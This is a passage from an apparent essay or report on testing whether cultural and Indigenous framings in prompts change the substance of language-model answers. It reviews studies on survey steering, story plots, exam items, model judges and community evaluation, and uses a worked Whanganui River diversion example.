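Any added text can change a model's answer, so *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) included a placebo in its tests. It compared ratings by GPT-4o and Claude under a plain prompt, a prompt with demographic details about a person, and a prompt with irrelevant information, which served as the placebo. The irrelevant information changed the ratings substantially, in some cases more than the demographic details did. But its effects followed no pattern, while those of the demographic details were more systematic.

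The size of a change is therefore poor evidence that the model has responded to the culture named in the prompt. The direction of the change and whether it appears each time are better evidence. An earlier study, *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023), found that the effect of adding demographic details depended strongly on how the prompt expressed them and on the model family.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question whether surveys measure anything stable in a model. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They kept the questions the same but reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries, which is 0.114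 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the rewritten letters. Telling the models to explain their reasoning before rating changed the ratings significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. The ratings changed most on long-term versus short-term orientation and almost not at all on attitudes to hierarchy.

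This matters for the suggested prompt about the house by the Waitepuru stream, which tells the model to set out what the pūrākau record before it gives advice. If the plain prompt asks only whether it is safe to build, a different answer might come from the instruction to reason first rather than from the pūrākau. A fairer plain prompt would also tell the model to set out the evidence about the stream first, without specifying which evidence.

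Khan and colleagues also tested whether prompts could make a model answer like people from a particular country. With a hand-written prompt, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.1 times the average distance between two countries. With an optimised prompt, it was 1.9 times, so a country's answers were still closer, on average, to another country's than to those of a model prompted to imitate them.

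The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because a country's position is the average of many people's answers, while a model had to pick one whole option each time, as a single person does. A single Turkish respondent would probably also be further from the Turkish average than the Brazilian average is. The result doesn't contradict the map studies, because a model can move closer to a country's position and still remain far from it. Khan and colleagues say that such surveys are not fundamentally invalid and that steering may work in particular circumstances.

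Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when the model had to favor one country, but when they added a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison. The commitment test for default answers carries the same risk of showing a preference that appears only because the model has to choose.

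### Why a country's average can't stand in for a people within it

A model that does well on New Zealand won't necessarily do well on Māori. Suppose a people makes up 3 per cent of a country, and its members' average answer to a ten-point question is 3 points away from everyone else's. Their answers shift the national average by only 0.09 points. A model could match that average exactly and still be almost 3 points wrong about the people's own average.

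The surveys also include too few members of a small people to correct the error. The Slovak sample that Czolgowski and Iyasele used has about 1,200 respondents, so a group making up 3 per cent of it would have 36 people. Splitting them by sex, four age groups and three levels of education would leave an average of one or two people in each subgroup. Czolgowski and Iyasele had to drop every subgroup with fewer than ten respondents, which removed nine of their 72 personas. Zhang and colleagues included Australia and New Zealand, but they described each persona only by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, which don't distinguish Māori respondents from other New Zealanders.

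Even a large survey of Māori alone would not measure a Māori knowledge system, because a survey counts each person's opinion equally, whereas a knowledge system includes rules about who may speak on a subject. Albert Marshall wants recognised Elders to check what people put forward as Mi'kmaw knowledge, and an average over every Mi'kmaw adult would leave out that check. The questions also limit what the survey can show, because its organisers chose them for use in every country. None of the ten used for the map is about what people owe to a stream or who may tell its story.

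### Stories with local symbols and one plot

Writing a story gives a model more freedom than answering a survey. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities, 11,800 in all. The prompt asked only for a 1,500-word "potential" story of a given nationality, such as Norwegian or Angolan.

The settings varied with the nationality. Norwegian stories had fjords, and Palestinian and Israeli ones had olive trees. But most stories followed one plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community is losing touch with its past, and fixes this by organising an event. In a Ghanaian story, the young people are absorbed in their phones until the protagonist holds a festival and teaches them traditional dances. In the American stories, a woman typically comes home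 from the big city and saves her town in much the same way.

Local details were often wrong or came from an outsider's idea of the country. Many Norwegian heroines were named Freya, which is rare in Norway today, and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories were titled "The Whispering Pines", although deep pine forests seldom grow beside fjords. The plot wasn't typically Norwegian either. In the best-known Norwegian folk tales, a boy called Askeladden leaves his family, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half the kingdom, but doesn't go back to revive his village.

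Naming a nationality changed some themes. Soldiers appear in several Palestinian stories, and at least one ends with the conflict unresolved. In the Israeli stories the war is more distant, and the opponent may be a property developer or a few masked individuals. Even so, most of the characters respond by organising their community, as they do in the American and Norwegian stories.

Rettberg and Wigers read the stories from four countries closely, sampled many others and used word counts for the rest, so they may have missed exceptions. They also tested only one small model. The prompt may explain part of the result, because "a Norwegian story" can be read as a story about being Norwegian, and heritage is an obvious subject for one. Rettberg and Wigers leave open whether the prompt or the model produced the shared plot. A fuller prompt might have produced more variety, but Rathore's more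 specific prompts for three Indian traditions also led to stories that resembled one another.

In many of the Norwegian stories, a forest spirit warns the heroine that people and nature are out of balance, and she restores the balance by bringing the village together. These themes are close to those of the "Indigenised" answer about life's purpose in the study by Bennett and colleagues. If a model writes this way about Norway, the same themes in an "Indigenous" answer are weak evidence that it has used anything Indigenous. The model may produce them whenever a prompt suggests heritage.

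A cue sometimes does change the plot, though not necessarily for the better. *Insidious by Design* had four chatbots complete stories from openings, such as someone getting out of bed, that were identical except for the character's name, and it tested twelve South African names. Nompilo Tshuma, an Ndebele or Zulu name, led to a character from a poor area whose family makes sacrifices for her. Schalk, an Afrikaner name, led to a young man with a plan, a bursary and an engineering society to join. The study was small and exploratory, but it shows that a model can change a character's actions and motives based on a stereotype.

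### When the model knows the fact and still gets the story wrong

Missing knowledge explains only some of these faults. For *TALES* (2025), Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues had six models write 540 stories, in English and 13 Indian languages, set in 71 cities, towns and villages across India. Then 108 local readers each marked the errors in five stories about their own area. They found misrepresentations in 88 per cent of the stories, with an average of 5.4 per story.

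The readers caught errors that an outsider would probably miss. In an earlier round of interviews and surveys, which the team used to develop its error categories, one participant said that stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar would not sell chicken tikka, because selling meat there would violate religious customs. Another noticed that a story set in Kolkata called the floor decorations at a wedding *rangoli*, the widely known term, instead of *alpana*, the Bengali one, which is an example of flattening. A third said, "I would say the writer is not from India".

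The 88 per cent includes spelling mistakes and failures of logic as well as cultural errors, and linguistic errors were the most common kind in Indian languages. In the English stories, outright cultural inaccuracies averaged 0.8 per story. Each story had only one reader, who was asked to look for errors, and the readers marked no human-written stories for comparison. The differences between models are still informative. Aya 32B, which its developers designed to be multicultural, averaged 7.8 misrepresentations per story, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.9 despite including more local detail.

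The team then turned the errors into separate questions. If a story had named the wrong food for a festival, for instance, a question might ask which food people eat there. The models answered 76.9 per cent of these questions correctly in English and 59.8 per cent in Indian languages, so in many cases a model had made an error it could have corrected if asked. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that models often fail to apply information in a long text even when they can give it in answer to a direct question, which agrees with what Miao and colleagues found for units of measurement.

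For an Indigenous framing, this means that a model that correctly answers "What is a pūrākau?" may still not use one properly when giving advice about building. A poor answer under the framing also doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. In the India results, stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more misrepresentation than stories set in the largest cities. This suggests that models represent smaller places less accurately, and the flat land beside one stream is smaller still.

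### Exam questions with a cultural first sentence

It is easiest to tell whether a cultural reference matters in an exam question, because a reader can delete the reference and see whether the right answer changes. In *STEM item generation*, Lambert and Jones (2026) asked the free version of ChatGPT-4o for 100 multiple-choice questions for a first-year biology exam, then for 100 "culturally responsive" ones. Culturally responsive teaching lets students draw on what they know from their own communities.

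ChatGPT usually mentioned the culture in an opening sentence and then asked a standard biology question. One item reads, "A Cambodian biologist preserves wild rice strains. Why is genetic diversity important?" A student could answer the question without reading the first sentence. Other openings relied on stereotypes, such as a Chinese herbalist in a question about which part of a cell produces energy.

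The instruction did change which parts of biology the exam covered. Lambert and Jones made both requests from Lambert's account, a new account, and an account they had filled with material from far-right news sites. The table gives the number of questions per hundred on four topics, before and after the request for cultural responsiveness.

| Topic | Lambert's account | New account | Far-right account |
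|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 13 → 36 | 4 → 44 | 1 → 6 |
| The cell | 29 → 8 | 55 → 4 | 39 → 7 |
| Genetics | 24 → 9 | 18 → 12 | 34 → 5 |
| Animal structure and function | 11 → 11 | 3 → 19 | 17 → 55 |

Lambert reports that farming, ecology, plants and food rose from 26 to 70 per cent of the exam, and that questions on working out inherited traits disappeared. ChatGPT evidently linked culture with the land and with food. Students who took the "responsive" exam would have had less chance to show what they knew about genetics. But the change did not make the individual questions depend on cultural knowledge.

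The content of the "culturally responsive" questions also depended on the account. In the far-right account, a quarter of them mentioned Christians, God, missionaries or churches, and another 8 per cent mentioned patriots or soldiers. Lambert and Jones tried only one account of each kind, so some differences may be due to chance, but that many references to religion and patriotism probably came from the account's history. They recommend using a new account for such work. A request for "an Indigenous perspective" is just as vague, and a user's earlier conversations could influence the answer in the same way.

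One question in Lambert's set came closer to using local knowledge. It described people in rural Ghana using neem, a tree, as a natural pesticide, and asked how neem works. The practice is the subject of the question, so nobody could delete it. But the correct answer was that neem disrupts insects' hormones, which a student would learn from a textbook and not from the farmers. The exam format partly explains this, since a multiple-choice question needs one correct answer, and in a biology exam that answer comes from the course. A question about how the farmers know when and where to use neem would have tested their knowledge.

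## Test whether the substance changed

Deleting an exam question's opening sentence quickly shows whether the culture in the question mattered. Longer answers are harder to test because their words, reasoning and advice can each change separately, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the people named in the prompt. Researchers have tried most of the eight steps below individually, but the full sequence is a suggestion and has not been tested.

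| Step | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask the plain question ten times, each in a new conversation. | The baseline for all five things a framing may change |
| 2. Ask it ten more times with the framing. | Any change in words, themes, evidence or conclusion |
| 3. Replace the framing with irrelevant text of the same length. | Whether evidence or conclusion changes without the framing |
| 4. Swap in another people's name. | Whether themes, evidence and conclusion are specific to one people |
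| 5. Strip the cultural vocabulary and compare what remains. | Words, as opposed to everything else |
| 6. Ask what would change the conclusion. | Evidence and conclusion |
| 7. Trace each claim to a source. | Traceable source |
| 8. Have people from the named community read the answers blind. | Themes, evidence and conclusion, as members understand them |

### A river question with a public text to check against

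The following example is about the Whanganui River, which flows from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. The answers are invented, and no model produced them. The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* recognises the river as Te Awa Tupua, an indivisible and living whole with physical and metaphysical elements, and makes it a legal person. Section 13 sets out four values that represent the river's essence. The Act carries out a settlement that representatives of Whanganui Iwi, the Māori people of the river, signed in 2014, so a tester can compare an answer with a text that their representatives agreed to.

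The plain question is: "A power company wants to divert water from the headwaters of the Whanganui River into another catchment. Should the council approve it? Set out the relevant considerations, then give your advice." The framed version adds: "Use the four values in section 13 of the Te Awa Tupua Act. Do not speak as a member of Whanganui Iwi." The instruction to set out considerations first is in both versions, so it can't explain a difference between the answers.

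Suppose the default answer advises approval if the company leaves enough water for the fish. A framed answer could mention all four values and still give the same advice for the same reason.

| Value in the Act | A surface change | A substantive change |
|---|---|---|
| The river is the source of spiritual and physical sustenance | Calls the river life-giving | Counts spiritual harm as harm, even if the fish survive |
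| It is an indivisible whole from the mountains to the sea | Calls the river a living whole | Objects to sending its water into another catchment, however much remains |
| "I am the River and the River is me" | Praises the people's deep bond with the river | Requires the people responsible for the river to take part in the decision |
| Small and large streams form one river | Mentions the tributaries | Treats taking water from a headwater stream as taking it from the whole river |

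The right-hand column is one reading of the values, and people of the river may interpret them differently. But Horizons' *Tupua te Kawa*, a public document on applying the values, does treat them as duties, which bind the members of the river's strategy group collectively. An answer that uses the values only as praise leaves out these duties.

The framed answer could support a version of the diversion that returns the water to the river and has the people's agreement, and its reasoning would still differ from the default answer's.

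### Repeats and placebos

Some difference between plain and framed answers will arise by chance. If three of ten plain answers oppose the diversion and five of ten framed answers do, the gap is less than one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. *The Quine Test* (2026), which examines how well a model's written description of itself preserves its behaviour, measures this variation by rerunning the same prompt and comparing each model with itself. A user can do something similar by splitting the ten plain answers into two groups of five. If those groups differ as much as the plain and framed answers do, the framing has not been shown to have an effect.

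Adding any long passage to a prompt may also change the answer, as irrelevant details did in the annotation study. *The Quine Test* therefore included a placebo, a 529-word passage about ocean currents. For the river question, a passage about the history of the bicycle would be safer, because ocean currents might suggest ideas about water. The placebo should be as long as the framing and appear in the same part of the prompt.

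A bicycle passage can't show whether the Act's values had more effect than a general reminder about nature would. Testing that requires another control, such as "Consider the river's long-term health and the communities that depend on it", which doesn't name a specific people. If this sentence produces the same objections as the four values, the model may have taken only a general environmental theme from them. The match wouldn't prove this, because different lines of reasoning can lead to the same objection.

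### Swapping the people's name

The Act's values are specific to one river, so a test that swaps one people for another needs a more general question. A tester could ask whether a power company should divert a river on a people's land, and request separate answers from the perspectives of Whanganui Iwi, the Mi'kmaq and the Yolŋu. If only the names and greetings differ between the answers, the model has treated the three peoples as interchangeable.

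Suppose the tester collects 20 answers for each people, removes the names, places and cultural terms, and asks readers to match the 60 answers to the three peoples. The readers get 24 right, or 40 per cent. Guessing would get a third right:

expected number right = 60 × 1/3 = 20

standard error = √(60 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 3.65

difference = (24 − 20) / 3.65 ≈ 1.1 standard errors

Readers who guessed would get 24 or more right about one time in six, so the result doesn't show that the answers are distinct. It doesn't show that they are the same either, because readers would need 28 right to be more than two standard errors above chance, and readers with a true success rate of 45 per cent would reach 28 less than half the time. A larger test would help, because the same 40 per cent over 240 answers would be 2.2 standard errors above chance. These calculations assume that the matches are independent,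 so five readers judging the same 12 answers would not count as 60 separate trials.

Running the matching test both before and after removing the cultural terms can show how much the answers differ beyond vocabulary. If readers match 90 per cent of the original answers but only 40 per cent of the stripped ones, most of what distinguished the answers was vocabulary. This is a human counterpart to Rathore's comparison of each story with its own and other traditions.

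Even a clear success can mislead, because readers can recognise a people from a stereotype. The swap may also change more than the tester intended. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) points out that changing one attribute in a prompt can alter the model's choices about attributes the prompt leaves open. Replacing "Whanganui Iwi" with "Mi'kmaq" may lead a model to answer for a different country, with different laws and climate. The prompts should therefore describe the same kind of river and specify which law, if any, the answer should consider.

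### Strip the vocabulary, then change a fact

The tester strips a framed answer by removing greetings and quotations and replacing each cultural term with a plain English explanation. They then list the advice, reasons, evidence and people to consult, and compare this list with one from a plain answer. For the river question, a surface answer would reduce to the default advice about leaving enough water for the fish, while a substantive one would still contain the objection to moving water between catchments.

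Stripping can also remove substance, since some ideas depend on their original language. Replacing *whakapapa* with "family tree", for example, loses its links to rivers and mountains. A full explanation is fairer than the nearest English word, but neither would preserve Murdena Marshall's innermost circle. A difference that remains after stripping is therefore good evidence that the substance changed, but if none remains, the translation may have removed it.

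The tester can next ask what facts would reverse the advice in each answer. For the plain answer, that might be evidence that the fish would die, while for the framed one it might be the return of the water to the river, or the agreement of the people responsible for it. If only evidence about the fish would reverse either answer, the values probably didn't affect the reasoning.

A model can invent a plausible reason for an answer it has already given, so it is better to change the fact and ask again in a new conversation. Suppose the tester adds, "Studies show that the diversion would not harm the fish." The plain answer should become more favourable to the diversion. A framed answer that really relied on the river being one whole should keep that objection, although it may drop others. This test also needs several repeats, because a model may give way to any fact a user emphasises.

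### Trace the claims

For the tracing step, the tester marks each factual claim as supported, contradicted or not found. The river example offers several useful traps:

- **"The Act bans diversions."** This is false. Section 15 requires decision makers under certain laws to take the values into account, and allows them to treat the values as determining factors, but leaves them their discretion. In section 16, the New Zealand Parliament also left existing rights to water unchanged.
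- **"Whanganui Iwi have opposed a diversion before."** This is true. Section 69 records that they consider the diversion of the headwaters for the Tongariro power scheme inconsistent with their *tikanga*, or customary law, values and practices. It also admits that the Crown failed to consult them.
- **"The Act gives no weight to electricity."** This is false. The same section acknowledges the river's significant contribution to the national supply.
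- **"I speak for the river."** No chatbot can claim this. The Act gives that function to Te Pou Tupua, an office held by two people, one nominated by the iwi with interests in the river and the other on behalf of the Crown.

A real source can still be out of date. *Ngati Rangi Trust v Manawatu Wanganui Regional Council* (2004), a court decision on the Tongariro water diversion scheme, describes such diversions as "culturally unacceptable to Maori". An answer could cite it correctly for that point, but a 2006 decision reversed its ruling on how long the permits should last, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor.

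The tester should also ask whose knowledge a source contains, since a paper about a people may include little from them. Three experts who work closely with Indigenous communities reviewed the results of *IKTRACE* (2026), a project that identifies Indigenous knowledge in academic literature. They wanted it to state how much the community had contributed to each source document.

Tracing shows whether a claim has support, but not whether the claim affected the advice. An answer could quote section 13 accurately and then give advice that doesn't reflect it. The Act is also an unusually easy test because it is public and well known. A model that handles it well may still invent material about a people with few published accounts.

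### Score knowledge apart from fluency

Good writing can hide missing knowledge, so a tester needs to score writing and knowledge separately. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* provides a rubric for this. The paper's 296 questions come from Igbo community sources and cover subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. Each question has a multiple-choice version and an open version, in which the model has to explain the cultural reasoning in two to four sentences.

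| Score | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fidelity | Accurate and specific to the culture | Partly accurate or superficial | Wrong, invented or blank |
| Representational richness | Detailed, nuanced and grounded in the culture | Basic or vague detail | No meaningful cultural content |
| Linguistic quality | Fluent and grammatical | Understandable despite errors | Mostly unintelligible, or in the wrong language |
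| Pragmatic proficiency | Fits the situation fully | Fits it partly | Off-topic or unsuitable |

An Igbo linguist who is a native speaker scored 1,415 open answers to 59 of the questions, without knowing which model had written them. The answers came from eight models, which received the instructions and questions in English, in Igbo or in a mixture of the two. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, the average scores across the three language conditions were as follows, to two decimal places:

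| Model | Language | Pragmatic | Fidelity and richness (same score for each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.99 | 1.26 | 0.53 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 1.74 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.94 | 1.01 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.00 | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.93 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.35 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

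GPT-4o mini scored perfectly for language but close to zero for knowledge. It chose the right option for 87.0 per cent of the multiple-choice items but gave a fully correct explanation for only 2.3 per cent of the open ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 97.2 per cent of the multiple-choice items right and fully explained 26.0 per cent of the open ones. A multiple-choice test alone would therefore have greatly overstated what these models could explain.

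The rubric has four headings, but its scores seem to distinguish fewer than four qualities. Fidelity and richness had the same score for every answer. The researchers argue that detail built on a false premise isn't real richness, which explains the low scores, but an accurate, sparse answer should still have scored higher on fidelity than on richness. For seven of the eight models, the pragmatic score is also close to half the language score. The linguist seems to have distinguished mainly between correct and incorrect answers, and between readable and unreadable ones.

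Only one person did the scoring and was told to give the lower mark when unsure, so a second expert might have given higher marks. The models tested are also well behind those now in use. Still, strict marking alone can't easily explain such a large gap between fluency and knowledge, and a tester can use the rubric with newer models. For the river question, an answer that states the four values correctly but doesn't apply them would get 2 for fidelity and 1 for richness.

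### An insider's tone is not knowledge

A warm, first-person answer can make readers think the model knows a culture from within. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) built FRANZ, a tool that classifies the manner of an answer but not its correctness. They collected about 376,000 questions from Reddit communities connected with seven countries and had three models answer them. Two versions of Llama labelled the answers for insider or outsider stance, generalisations about groups, human-like expressions such as empathy, and conversational qualities such as relevance.

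To check Llama's labels, two people each reviewed 150 question-and-answer pairs per task, making 4,500 judgements in all. The table shows each person's acceptance rate for some of the labels.

| Label | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Insider stance | 75% | 100% |
| Outsider stance | 99% | 96% |
| Generalises about a group | 71% | 71% |
| Does not generalise | 100% | 98% |
| Empathy | 94% | 95% |
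| Relevance | 51% | 73% |

The tool is evidently better at recognising an outsider's stance than an insider's. The annotators also checked existing labels instead of labelling the answers themselves, which may have made them agree more often.

The tool usually found an insider's stance more often in answers that expressed empathy. Pawar and colleagues warn that human or automated evaluators may mistake expressions of empathy for cultural nuance. They also acknowledge that the same Llama model judged both features and may have responded to words such as "I" and "we" in each case. The study covers countries rather than Indigenous peoples, but the river example carries the same risk, because "I feel the river's pain" sounds like an insider speaking and adds nothing to the reasoning. A tester can rewrite the plain and framed answers in the same neutral tone before asking anyone to judge their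 substance.

### What readers from the community can judge

Some faults are noticeable only to insiders, such as the humming engine in Menzies's fishing-boat essay. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated the problem with a wink, an example the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up. A wink and an involuntary twitch look the same, so a "thin" description of the eyelid misses what the wink means, while a "thick" description includes it. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) applies this distinction to language models. It argues that a score of 90 per cent on cultural questions doesn't establish cultural depth, and that users give an answer its cultural meaning in a particular exchange.

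Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, studied how people make such judgements. They asked 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to assess AI-generated images of their own cultures, first alone and then in four-hour workshops. The participants looked for five kinds of fault:

- **Incorrectness:** a known object is wrong, such as the shape of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
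- **Missingness:** something expected is absent, such as beaches in pictures of an island.
- **Lack of specificity:** a sari belongs to another region.
- **Incoherence:** the parts don't belong together, such as people boating at a Sikh temple.
- **Wrong connotation:** a plausible detail carries an unwelcome meaning, such as a beard on every Pakistani man.

A source check would catch the tower but would probably miss most of the others. The participants often struggled to explain what was wrong, saying things such as "there's a vibe", and a fixed checklist would have missed that knowledge. Some participants preferred a clean, modern image of their city, while others wanted its stray cats and electricity poles. Reporting only an average score would hide this disagreement.

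These findings come from images in South Asia, so they are indirect evidence about written answers from an Indigenous knowledge system. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it involved named peoples. Nineteen members of five African communities, including the Luo and the Hausa, assessed 199 illustrated stories about managing diabetes. Recognisable names, foods and places were not enough to make a story fit. The fit also depended on how people prepared the food, how they addressed one another, and where and when things happened.

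This kind of evaluation takes time. Each participant had an hour of training, a week of practice on 20 stories and another hour of discussion. They then assessed 40 stories alone before joining three group sessions of about two hours each. The groups recorded about 30 hours of discussion. The participants' judgements apply only to their own communities and these stories, and Qadri and colleagues accept that thick evaluation is hard to scale or generalise. They recommend using it alongside thin checks, which are adequate for details like the shape of a tower.

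Outsiders don't judge the answers as well as community members do. Participants in the South Asian workshops thought outsiders would mistake stereotypes for accurate images, and one admitted he would judge pictures of Africa through his own bias. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project with educators in Hawaiʻi, likewise notes that audits often miss harms when auditors lack relevant experience or cultural knowledge.

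For the river question, the tester could give people from Whanganui Iwi plain, framed and placebo answers in random order, including one written by a community member if possible. The readers would first work alone, saying which reasons they recognise, what is missing and whether they would accept the advice. A discussion afterwards would bring out disagreements. Comparing each reader's marks for different answers is safer than comparing scores between peoples, because people use rating scales differently. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters favoured the middle of a scale more than Americans did.

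Readers in a blind test don't know who is speaking. A reader might accept a text and then object on learning that a machine wrote it, and under the Yolŋu rule about telling only one's own story, that objection could be decisive. The tester should therefore reveal the sources at the end and ask readers again whether they accept each text. Even then, the approval of a few readers isn't approval by a whole people.

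### Why a language model is a weak judge

Developers often ask another language model to mark answers because it is fast and cheap. *CURE* offers some support for this practice. Three trained annotators marked 400 answers, and the correlations between their marks and the model judge's ranged from 0.72 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But 38 per cent of the 78 answers with large disagreements involved distinctions between subgroups, which an Indigenous framing depends on.

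In the African study, the reliability of five model judges depended heavily on the community. Their scores correlated strongly with the Luo participants' scores (0.82 to 0.89). For the amaXhosa, none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the Xichangana stories, the judges scored 35 to 45 points higher than the community did on a 100-point scale. Ochieng and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model judge against each community's own judgements before relying on it.

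The Igbo evaluation found a similar problem with knowledge, but not with fluency. Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as a judge, gave the same language score as the linguist for 90.9 per cent of 1,238 answers. But it gave an average fidelity score of 0.574, while the linguist gave 0.054. With only one human rater, we can't tell how much of that gap came from the model scoring too high and how much from the linguist scoring too low.

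*JuICE* (2026) tested newer judges against more people. Forty-four native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 answers and checked further possible errors suggested by two models. In one error, a story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. No model judge caught more than 48 per cent of the errors that people found. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge overall, was correct on 46 per cent of the passages it flagged. This figure may understate its accuracy, because an error counted only if all the human checkers agreed on it. Judges detected subtler errors better when given a list of error types with examples.

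Telling the judge to act as a member of the culture does not reliably fix the problem. *Jury Duty* (2026) tested models that judge images and found that they still agreed more closely with some cultural groups than others, even when given a cultural persona or examples of a group's own judgements. A model told to mark the river answers as a Whanganui elder could give high marks to the stereotypes that the test should catch. The model is more useful for listing each answer's claims and reasons so that a person can check them.

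## The extra work this puts on users

Users who want more than the default answer have to do extra work. The table divides this work into five parts, using the example of the house by the Waitepuru stream.

| Part of the work | In the example | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Seeing that the default answer relies only on a flood map and an engineer | Some idea that another account exists |
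| Knowing what to ask for | Asking for the pūrākau about this stream | The people's name and the right concept |
| Writing and repeating | Typing the framing again in each new conversation | Time |
| Checking | Finding out whether the pūrākau exists and whether the answer reads it correctly | A recognised source, or someone to ask |
| Correcting | Telling the model what is wrong, or rewriting the answer | Knowledge to put in place of the error |

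Most of the evidence about this extra work comes from interviews and surveys in which people described their effort but researchers did not time it. One experiment recorded people's corrections as they made them, but it tested automatic writing suggestions instead of prompts.

### Noticing that the answer does not fit

A friend of the anthropologist Gareth Barkin asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply, in flawless Indonesian, advised him to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, Barkin (2026) calls this American advice, poorly suited to a society that gives more weight to consensus and harmony. His friend noticed the mismatch, but Barkin thinks many users would not.

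Barkin also tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the Indonesian word *malu*. It is usually translated as "shame", but anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people. When he asked for a definition, the models' answers included this social side. When he only used the word in a scenario, all three responses treated it as a private feeling to manage. *TALES* found the same trouble applying knowledge when models wrote stories about India, so asking for a definition is a poor way to notice the problem. Barkin's article gives no counts, so we can't tell how often the models failed.

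People often adapt foreign media to their own values. Muslim viewers in Kano, in northern Nigeria, for example, read Bollywood films as lessons in Islamic propriety. Barkin argues that chatbots differ because those viewers could see where the films came from, whereas a chatbot gives advice in the user's own language and in a friendly tone. Many users do know that ChatGPT is American, but they can't tell from that which sentences of its advice depend on American assumptions.

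### Knowing what to ask for

Hawaiian teachers have described what happens after a user notices the problem. In *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15 educators (*kumu*) and interviewed four about using language models to prepare computer science lessons that draw on Hawaiian culture. All the educators worked in public schools with Kaiapuni programmes, which teach mainly in Hawaiian (ʻŌlelo Hawaiʻi).

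One kumu, a technology educator, had some success after she asked for output "from an Indigenous Hawaiian epistemology". Her wording is close to a framework prompt, though it doesn't name a concept. She objected to having to add it: "It shouldn't have to be requested separately." She found it strange that a tool would assume someone asking for Hawaiian language wanted a Western perspective.

A second kumu, who is not from Hawaiʻi, said that even after a specific request the model "kind of just moves the words around". A third, a librarian, said she had to force the tool to use Hawaiian terms and still got phrases such as "lush tropical paradise". The researchers did not compare the three teachers' prompts or outputs, so the different results could be due to the wording, the model, the topic or the teachers' own standards.

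When the survey asked how comfortable the kumu were with writing prompts for teaching materials, four chose "not comfortable", five "slightly comfortable" and only two "moderately" or "very comfortable". Some of this is inexperience, because four of the 15 had never used AI and none used it more than occasionally. Training could help, although one kumu complained about online courses with six-hour videos. But a course on how to phrase prompts doesn't teach people which Hawaiian concept a lesson on computing should start from.

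People who lack guidance often copy prompts from one another. In *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 128 instructions that ChatGPT and Claude users had shared on Reddit. GPT-4o sorted them by ten problems in how models deliver knowledge, such as excessive hedging, flattery and unreliable citations, and two experts checked its labels. About 92 per cent addressed at least one problem, and 80 per cent addressed several. These figures don't describe users in general, because people who share such instructions have already noticed a problem.

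The most common approach was to forbid a default behaviour. One user wrote "im not american" and listed the units the model must never mention, including Fahrenheit, miles and pounds. Others told the model to be the most qualified expert, or invented numbered settings for the length of its answers. Clark and colleagues call such prompts folklore, because people trust whoever shared them and pass them on without measuring whether they work.

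A ban on Fahrenheit is easy to write and check. The kumu's request is much harder to write as a ban, because no list of forbidden words would make a model weigh evidence as a Hawaiian elder might.

Clark and colleagues also offer a formal definition of the mismatch. They describe a user's preferences about knowledge as

*E*ᵤ = ⟨*r*, *p*, *t*⟩

where *r* runs from 0, for a user who wants above all to avoid false statements, to 1, for one who wants above all to miss nothing. The second term, *p*, ranks the possible answers, and *t* lists the aids the user wants, such as citations. If *E*ₛ describes in the same terms what the system delivers, there is a problem when the distance *d*(*E*ᵤ, *E*ₛ) exceeds an acceptable limit. They don't say how to calculate the distance, so the formula organises the problem without measuring anyone's effort. It also treats all the preferences as belonging to one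 person, which doesn't fit rules such as the Yolŋu one about telling only one's own story.

### Checking takes the knowledge that the user lacks

Australian teachers have to include Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures in their lessons, and more than half of those over 35 say they lack confidence in doing so. Scott Alterator and three colleagues tested what such teachers would get from ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. They made their prompts gradually more complex to imitate teachers with different levels of knowledge.

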